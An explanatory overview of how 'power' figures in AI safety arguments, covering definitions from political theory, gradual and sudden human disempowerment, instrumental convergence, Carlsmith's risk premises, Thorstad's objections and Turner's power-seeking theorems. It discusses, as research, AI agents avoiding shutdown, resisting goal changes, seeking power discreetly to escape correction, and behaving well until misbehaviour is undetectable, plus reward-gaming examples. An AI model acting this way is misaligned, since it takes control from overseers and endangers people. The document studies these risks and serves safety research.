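# Power in AI safety: power-seeking, human disempowerment and the balance of power between humans and AI agents

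## What "power" means in arguments about AI

Power is a central concept in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field's argument about catastrophe concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions in a row with little human supervision. Researchers ask whether such agents will try to gain power, how humans might lose it, and who will hold it afterwards. The worry is mainly about misaligned systems, whose goals or behaviour differ from what their developers or users intend, though some of the arguments don't depend on misalignment. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) write that power comes up in discussions of power-seeking as an instrumental goal, the sudden or gradual disempowerment of humans, and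 the balance of power, both between people and AI systems and in international governance. They also consider power, in the sense of an ability to pursue many different goals, to be one of the things a good life requires.

In arguments about AI, the word "power" covers situations that have little in common. An AI agent working on a company's computers might gain access to a server that its task did not require, which would let it do more than before, whatever its goal is. A state once funded by taxes on people's work might come to be funded by taxes on AI profits. Its citizens would still vote and officials would still count the votes, but the government would have less and less reason to care what citizens think. If a company head replaced the staff with a million AI workers, orders that senior managers could once have blocked, or employees refused, would be carried out without opposition.

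People would call each of these a change in power, but the changes are different. The agent only gained options and did not make anybody do anything. The citizen lost influence without anyone taking it from her. The company head gained command because the people whose cooperation he needed were no longer involved. An argument that moves from one of these situations to another has to show how the first leads to the second, and much of the disagreement about AI and power is about whether anyone has shown this.

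### Power to and power over

An agent has *power to* when it can bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes it wants. Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he defined a person's power as the present means to some future good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that the word comes from Latin and French verbs meaning "to be able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) groups both writers together and contrasts them with a tradition that defines power as getting other people to do what you want. This second sense is *power over*, an agent's ability to determine what another agent does, gets or can choose.

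The classic statement of "power over" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, quotes a translation in which the actor may be a group and can carry out its will "even against the resistance of others". The word "even" implies that resistance need not occur, so an actor whom nobody dares to oppose also has power in Weber's sense.

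Robert Dahl, a political scientist, tried in 1957 to make the idea exact enough to measure. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, imagines a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, and he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers. What counts is the difference that the command makes. Dahl writes the amount of A's power over B as

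M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. His example is a student called Jones. The chance that Jones reads a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100 if his professor leaves him alone and 99 in 100 if the professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over Jones, in this one matter and by this one means, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

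Dahl also separates the base of power from the means of using it. The base consists of the resources an actor could exploit, such as a president's veto, and has no effect until someone exploits it. The AI agent with its extra server has acquired a base, but whether it has power over anyone depends on what it could use the server to get people to do.

Dahl confines his definition to relations among people, but nothing in the formula depends on that, so it can also be applied to AI agents. The formula also leaves out intent, so M can be high even if A never aimed at the effect. By this definition, a system that recommends videos could have a good deal of power over what people watch without having that power as a goal.

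The formula does not put all power on a single scale. Dahl asks whether he has more power, because he can get ten students to turn up for a Friday examination, or the New Haven police do, because they can stop about half of the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He concludes that any answer would be arbitrary, because no valid method combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability into one number. The claim that AI systems will have "more power than humanity" has the same problem.

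Theorists disagree about how "power over" relates to "power to". On one view, "power over" is one kind of "power to", namely the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and others hold that they are different concepts that should not be merged. Writers on AI often merge them. For example, Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Merging the two is convenient for studying takeovers and monopolies, but it makes it easy to forget that an actor can gain a great deal of "power to" without overriding anybody.

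The economist Amartya Sen brought power into the theory of welfare under the name "capability". In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that a person's situation depends on what she is able to do and be, and that looking only at income or satisfaction can mislead. For example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, adopt this idea and treat human power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, including goals the person does not currently have. One reason to include those goals is that people change their minds, and their actual goals are hard to identify anyway.

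### Power that nobody notices

It is fairly easy to see who has power over whom in a visible conflict. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes asked what happens when there is no visible conflict, and distinguished three dimensions of power. The simplest is winning decisions. Dahl had looked for a ruling elite in the city of New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed on key issues, and found that different groups won on different ones. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also control which issues come up for decision, so that some grievances never reach a vote. Lukes added a third dimension, shaping what people want. People who have come to want what suits the powerful will raise no grievances to suppress.

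All of this applies readily to AI. An AI agent that outbids every human trader wins decisions. An assistant that reads a manager's mail and passes on five options out of fifty sets the manager's agenda, and the manager may never learn what the other forty-five were. A chatbot that people consult every day about politics or their marriages may change what they want.

Power that works by shaping what people want is the hardest kind to establish, because people who have been manipulated look much the same from outside as people who have changed their minds for good reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, addresses this difficulty. It distinguishes what it calls situational disempowerment from mere change in behaviour, because technology changes behaviour all the time, usually by design. In one of its examples, a person writing a public comment might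 absorb from the assistant a view on whether economic needs should override environmental protection. The study counts this as disempowerment even though the person can still submit a comment that reflects their own values, because it defines disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities.

That differs from Sen's view and from Lukes's later one. In the second edition of his book, Lukes described power as a capacity that its holder may never use. On that view, the person writing the comment has not yet lost any power, unless the assistant has also changed what they are able to want.

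### Held or used, absolute or relative, owned by someone or by nobody

Whether unused power counts makes a large difference to how one judges an AI system that behaves well. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, counts it. He considers an AI that can only give advice, and defines a person's power as what that person can still guarantee for themselves *whatever* the advice is. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, in which a servant with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind. A trustworthy adviser on whom someone depends completely would therefore still leave that person with little power. By the standard of *Who's in Charge?*, the same person might have suffered no disempowerment, provided that their beliefs stayed accurate and their actions matched their values. Oberman's standard suits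 a reader who wants protection against a system that may later go wrong, while the standard of *Who's in Charge?* suits someone studying what has already gone wrong.

Oberman further argues that the power of humans and the power of AI systems need different definitions. He defines a person's power as what they can still secure, and an AI adviser's power as how far it could push the world from the course it would otherwise have taken, with the ability to cause damage counted in full. Using the same measure for both would, he argues, either credit the AI with the person's own resourcefulness or overlook messages that change nothing now but close off options.

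Power can also grow in absolute terms while shrinking in relative terms. A person and an AI agent might each start out able to reliably attain eight different goals. After a few years of working together, the person can attain sixteen and the agent a thousand. The person's "power to" has doubled, but the person would be in a much weaker position than before if the two came into conflict. Heitzig and Potham describe how this might happen without anyone intending it. An AI agent does research to help a human and shares every finding, but only the agent can understand some of them, so it gains more power than the human does. They call it debatable whether this is a problem, since the human gains power too. It looks harmless if what matters is the range of lives open to people, but less so if one doubts that the agent will keep helping.

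Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to a whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because economic growth would look excellent throughout.

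Lastly, some power belongs to no one in particular. A person in a rich country can buy coffee any morning because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interests, keep a large system running. The customer, along with millions of others, influences that system, though nobody granted them that influence. They have it because they have money, which they have mostly because their work is worth paying for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "systemic" conceptions of power focus on how a social system gives some people more ability to act than others. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that domination can be severe even where power is widely dispersed.

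The citizen in the opening example lost this structural kind of power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people in part because they need people's labour, and that a state that draws its revenue from AI profits will have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This could happen without any AI agent seeking power, as companies replace workers with cheaper AI and governments tax whatever is profitable. Whether events would go this way is contested, but the scenario is coherent, so evidence that AI agents do not seek power would not be enough to rule it out.

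### The terms in arguments about risk

The main terms in the debate lean on different senses of power.

| Term | Meaning | Sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Choosing actions because they gain or keep power; in the formal results, choosing actions that lead to states with more power | The agent's power to |
| Disempowerment | A large loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or the future, whether to AI systems, to institutions or to other people | Human power to |
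| Sudden disempowerment | Loss of human control through a takeover by one or more AI agents in a short time | AI agents' power over people |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power | Human power to, much of it structural |
| Balance of power | How the abilities of humans and AI agents to get their way against each other compare | Power over, in relative terms |
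| Concentration of power | A small group, human or AI, makes most of the decisions that matter and others cannot check it | Power over, in the hands of identifiable actors |

The entry for power-seeking contains two definitions, and an agent can meet one without meeting the other. Under the everyday definition, an agent seeks power only if it acts because the action will bring it power. A hiker who passes a gold mine on the way to the summit was not seeking gold. The formal definition depends only on where the agent's actions lead, so an AI agent might meet it without representing power to itself. This makes the formal claim easier to prove but also weaker. Under either definition, an agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. An argument from power-seeking to human disempowerment therefore needs a further premise, such as that the agent will take resources people depend on or stop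 people from switching it off.

Writers also disagree on the threshold for disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have lost influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A society that delegates hospital scheduling, or even monetary policy, to AI systems does not qualify if it could take the job back next year. The paper rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that this number does not show how influence is distributed among people. A world in which a few people decide for everyone could still score fairly high.

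Humanity as a whole might keep control of its AI systems while power becomes concentrated in a few people and most others lose any say. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, officials and intelligence chiefs, and company heads have needed boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could remove that need. The company head with a million AI workers, for example, gains power over others largely because they lose the ability to refuse him.

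Sudden and gradual disempowerment differ in how humans lose power as well as how fast. In the accounts that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes as conventional, AI systems rapidly seize control, so one agent wins and somebody could, at least in principle, have stopped it. In the gradual accounts, which the paper also criticises, institutions slowly drift away from serving human interests.

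### Goals, rewards and policies

Claims about what AI agents will seek rely on a few terms from decision theory and computer science. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. If a woman saves money to visit her sister and her neighbour saves for a racing bicycle, they have different final goals but share the instrumental goal of saving money. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents in general have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, even when their final goals are very different. Power is the most discussed candidate for such a shared goal.

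To analyse choices under uncertainty, theorists give each outcome a number, its *utility*, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot can take the ring road or try a bridge that is open three days out of four. If the bridge is open, the robot arrives early, which has a utility of 10. If it is closed, the robot arrives late, which has a utility of 2. The ring road always has a utility of 7. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the bridge, even though the ring road would have been better on one day in four.

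Most real tasks involve a sequence of choices. The standard model for them is the *Markov decision process*, which has four ingredients:

- a set of states, such as the robot's location and whether the bridge is open;
- the actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action;
- a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world and so defines what the agent is optimising.

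"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the modeller has to include it in the state. Oberman does this for the AI adviser by including the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. Each message can raise or lower that fraction.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state. An *optimal policy* gains the most expected reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward one step away counts at 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away at 81 per cent. An optimal policy is an idealisation, and a trained AI system may fall well short of it. The reward function that developers used in training also need not describe any goal that the finished system has.

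The model gives a way to define "power to" precisely. If the delivery robot has a key that opens every gate on an industrial estate, it can do at least as well as it could without the key, whichever address the reward function favours, because it can always leave the key unused. A state in which the robot holds the key is therefore good under many reward functions. POWER, the best-known formal definition of power in AI safety, is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions it might have had.

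## Why almost any goal might give an AI a reason to seek power

Much of the worry about power-seeking AI comes from applying the example of the delivery robot's key to money, computers and freedom from interference. If these things help with nearly every goal, people can predict that a capable AI agent will have a reason to get them without knowing what else it wants. Giving the agent a goal that sounds harmless would then not be enough to make it safe.

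### From drives to instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people designed them carefully. He listed several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced system, whatever its design, and called them "drives" because they would be there unless someone deliberately counteracted them. For example, a system that pursues goals would try to understand its own workings and improve itself. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

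The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most of those aims.

The first of Bostrom's two theses, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an extremely intelligent system might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a system could be very good at planning and still be unable to grasp those truths or be moved by them.

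According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This makes advanced AI somewhat more predictable than the orthogonality thesis alone suggests. Bostrom discusses five such goals: surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

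### How each instrumental goal gives power

Survival is the simplest case. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Survival is a precondition of "power to", since an agent that no longer runs can't bring about anything. However, software can copy itself, so an agent might not mind losing one copy if another will carry on with the same goal.

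Goal preservation is less obviously a form of power, because it doesn't widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent that wants to make paperclips today will expect more paperclips if it still wants them tomorrow, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Preserving the goal determines what the agent's future abilities will serve, so it is closer to "power over", since the agent keeps control of its later conduct and denies that control to developers who might want to retrain it. Bostrom lists several exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its own goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

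Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that goal preservation doesn't belong on the list at all. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to take the means to it. There is then no moment at which the agent is being irrational. The argument concerns what rationality requires and doesn't predict how any AI system will behave, which limits how much comfort it offers. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that people will plausibly build AI systems whose preferences protect themselves. Such a system would maximise something like

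E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ stands for the values the system has now. It judges every future state by its present values, so it will usually count a change of values as a loss. Whether rationality demands preferences of this kind matters less for safety than whether training produces them.

Better thinking and better technology let an agent get more out of what it already has, but they aren't always worth the resources they take. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that the sea squirt digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

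Resources are a base of power in Dahl's sense, and they can serve almost any purpose. Bostrom argues that even a very modest goal could give an agent a reason to acquire more of them without limit. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has done so. With more equipment it could check again and become 99.99 per cent sure. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the extra check raises its expected utility by 0.0009. An agent that maximises expected utility will check again even for this tiny gain, provided that checking has no drawbacks and no other action has a higher expected utility, and the same then applies to the next check.

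Bostrom says that agents may not find it worth the effort to acquire more resources if they lack easy ways of gathering them or have rivals of similar strength. His claim about unlimited acquisition applies mainly to a superintelligent agent that faces no serious opposition.

Such arguments claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines what "promotes" could mean here. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which Sharadin argues has to mean more likely than under some particular alternative. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes nearly every goal, but this isn't alarming, because an agent will seldom have only those two options. A reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be alarming, but many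 goals give no such reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. On the other main account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and Sharadin argues that this doesn't support the argument either.

The paperclip case partly answers Sharadin. The gum buyer wants the gum immediately and has no time to double-check anything, but an agent with plenty of time can nearly always use extra resources to make success slightly more certain. Extreme resources would therefore still promote its goal a little more than moderate ones. Sharadin says he is setting aside how strong such reasons to seek extreme resources are, but he thinks they are probably extremely weak. The dispute about Carlsmith's argument also centers on whether a very weak reason could be enough to make an agent dangerous.

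### Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle whether anyone will build agents of the relevant kind or how likely a catastrophe is. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to spell out the whole route. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world. Their models are also accurate enough to represent what gaining power over humans would let them do. He argues that by 2070:

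1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they'd meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, for instance by together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
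5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of all six. Giving each premise a 60 per cent chance yields about 5 per cent overall. Carlsmith's own total was also about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the original estimate subjective and highly unstable. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are best read as one proponent's judgement at the time.

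The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten the world. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith hypothesises that the two kinds of misbehaviour tend to go together in advanced agents. If a system plans strategically in pursuit of a flawed objective, one should expect its plans to include gaining or keeping power in some circumstances, because power is useful for objectives almost by definition.

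Carlsmith gives an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Neither team was rewarded for handling the blocks and ramps in the game, but both learned to take control of them because this made them more likely to win. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. The example shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody rewarded directly, though only inside the game and with objects the game provided.

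The later premises raise different questions. Carlsmith stresses that an AI system that seeks power may well fail to get it, and that people might contain a series of worsening incidents and correct the underlying problem. For the last premise, he assumes only that humans shouldn't lose power to systems they have lost control of, not that they should always keep it.

### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this argument needs a much stronger form of instrumental convergence than its defenders have established. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

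- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

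Bostrom's thesis contains the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad objects that the second doesn't follow, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would do so at great cost to others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Most people would find that prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

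The example does show that "power would be useful to it" can't be the whole argument. But the third claim, as Thorstad words it, is stronger than Carlsmith needs. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. His fifth premise also allows for the combined effect of many systems seeking power, so humanity might lose control even if no single system sought that much. A defender of the argument could therefore reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and keep the six premises, but would still have to explain why people would deploy even some systems with so little concern for human control.

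### How misaligned an agent would have to be

The usual explanation for why AI agents would disempower humans is that developers will deploy misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. To find disempowering humans worthwhile, an agent would have to care far too little about avoiding it, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else.

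Thorstad finds no evidence that the known failures of training go that far. One is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward function doesn't match what the developers want. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that works in training but produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when there were more keys than chests. These were very simple systems, and Thorstad argues that a model trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

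To illustrate this, he used a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being such a system and say whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

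GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much more capable models existed by the time Thorstad published. He acknowledges that it is far from the best model, but argues that even a weak model understands the instruction. This is good evidence against the old picture of an AI system that takes every order literally, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had a chance to gain power during a long task.

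### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that count against robbing it. An agent without such values wouldn't need a strong reason to take power, just as the paperclip maker doesn't need a strong reason to check its work again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, make this point in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They argue that such an AI could be dangerous just by being indifferent to people, without wishing to harm them. They add that an AI could in principle care deeply about humans, but they don't expect current methods to produce one reliably.

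This reply works only if training does leave some agents indifferent. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept that an advanced model will probably understand what its developers want. But its goals come from training, which strengthens whatever goals lead to high reward, including ones the developers didn't intend. Many real tasks involve acquiring resources, for example, so training might instead repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring them. Such a system would want resources for their own sake, even if they didn't help with its other goals.

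Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising power-seeking when developers see it may backfire, because power-seeking often leads to useful results, which human supervisors reward. If supervisors punish only what they notice, training may favour gaining power discreetly. More capable systems could then be harder to correct. Thorstad, by contrast, expects broader training to leave fewer mistakes.

Ngo and colleagues also consider agents with several goals, as in Thorstad's bank example. Suppose an AI system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it is good at finding new strategies, some of the profitable ones will probably count as honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. A goal of honesty that works well in ordinary cases might therefore fail when the system searches hard for loopholes. Ngo and colleagues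 accept that, with luck, the good goals an AI system learns will prevent serious misbehaviour. Their argument consists of hypotheses about future systems, and they don't show that such loopholes would let a system disempower humanity.

A model like GPT-4o can state moral reasons in its answers without acting on them. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave language models sample questions where the correct answer was always "A". The models picked up the pattern and answered "A" to new questions even when it was wrong, giving plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment, as long as openly seeking power wasn't worth the risk of people detecting and correcting it. Good answers therefore don't prove that a system is safe, but anyone who dismisses all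 good behaviour as possible pretence needs to say what would count as evidence of safety. Tests that give models an opportunity to misbehave are more informative than asking them whether they would.

Some proponents accept much of the criticism. Replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power too, and they don't usually wipe out their rivals. But Cappelen and his colleagues note that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligent AI. They also suggest that a desire for power or survival would be more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly replaced AI systems with newer models, took the products of their work and frustrated their goals. On this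 view, one has to estimate how likely an AI is to seek power, how badly people will treat it, and how likely a catastrophe would then be.

All of these replies add assumptions about how people will train or treat AI systems. These assumptions make the danger more plausible for some agents, but relying on them means giving up the claim that we can infer the danger while knowing almost nothing about the agent. Thorstad suggests that the weakness of the informal arguments has led a growing number of theorists to try to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power, though he thinks the theorems also fall short.

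## Theorems about optimal agents, and what they leave out

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to express instrumental convergence mathematically. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power, while others, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that they were imagining machines as people. Turner and his colleagues assumed no human-like urges and asked how many reward functions make a given action the best one. They later revised the paper, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on its model.

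### The definition of POWER

POWER puts a number on "power to", with each reward function standing for a goal. Turner and colleagues define it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state.
- V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, including R(s).
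- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent.
- E is the average over reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, or γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction brings this back to 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect if it made the best use of its position.

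### An example with three outcomes

Suppose an agent can go either to A, where it is switched off for good, or to a hub. From the hub it can go to B or C, where it stays forever. Being off can be a good or a bad outcome depending on the agent's goal, so A has a reward like every other state. Each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

At A, the agent receives the same reward at every step and can't change it, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. At the hub, it can choose whichever of B and C has the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. In the formal sense, the agent seeks more power by going to the hub than by going to A.

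What the agent will actually do depends on its reward function. It prefers the hub if

(1 − γ) · R(hub) + γ · max(R(B), R(C)) > R(A)

where "max" means the higher of the two rewards. Suppose the rewards are 0.8 at A, 0.1 at the hub, 0.9 at B and 0.3 at C. With γ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, so the agent prefers to be off. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and the agent goes to the hub.

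For a very patient agent, the single step at the hub hardly matters, so it compares A with the better of B and C. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers the hub for 2/3 of reward functions. An agent that cares only about the next step prefers the hub for half of them.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Similarly, suppose one road at a crossroads leads to a station with trains to three towns, and another leads directly to two of those towns. The station gives travellers more options, but it is a detour for anyone going to either of those two.

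### Counting by swapping rewards

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution, and nobody knows what distribution the goals of future AI systems will come from. If every reward function gave 1 at A and 0 everywhere else, A would have a POWER of 1 and the hub a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore use an argument that works for any distribution. They take a reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

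If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | A very patient agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | the hub |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | the hub |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | the hub |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | the hub |

Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping A's reward with B's or C's makes the hub the better choice. These swaps never produce the same reward function twice, so for each version that favours A, at least two favour the hub. The same holds for any three different numbers.

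Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled versions. Their general theorems apply when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with only the names of the states changed. The action that leaves more options then gets at least as many votes as the other. They point out that every version gets one vote, although some may be likelier than others in practice.

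Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Suppose such an agent could settle permanently in any of at least three states. For any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. For example, a robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, although it may well pass through. An agent can't pass through shutdown in the same way, so to end up somewhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

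The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If going left means being killed by a ghost and going right leaves thousands of other outcomes available, most reward functions favour going right, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that real agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could, and would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

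### Agents that don't act optimally

Real AI systems seldom act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument also applies to agents that aren't optimal, as long as their way of making decisions is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be the reward function that developers use in training. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be shuffled in n ways into settings that avoid it, and no two of the resulting settings are the same, then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the example with the hub, n is 2.

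Many ways of making decisions meet this condition. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple), an agent meets it if it chooses the outcome with the highest utility, chooses at random, or takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only if the number is 1. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, doesn't meet it.

The theorem has little to do with motives, since even an agent that chooses at random meets its condition. Such an agent doesn't want or plan anything, but it survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since developers want to direct AI systems at many different tasks, and that most reward functions will therefore produce agents that seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking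 theorems do not show*, objects that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument.

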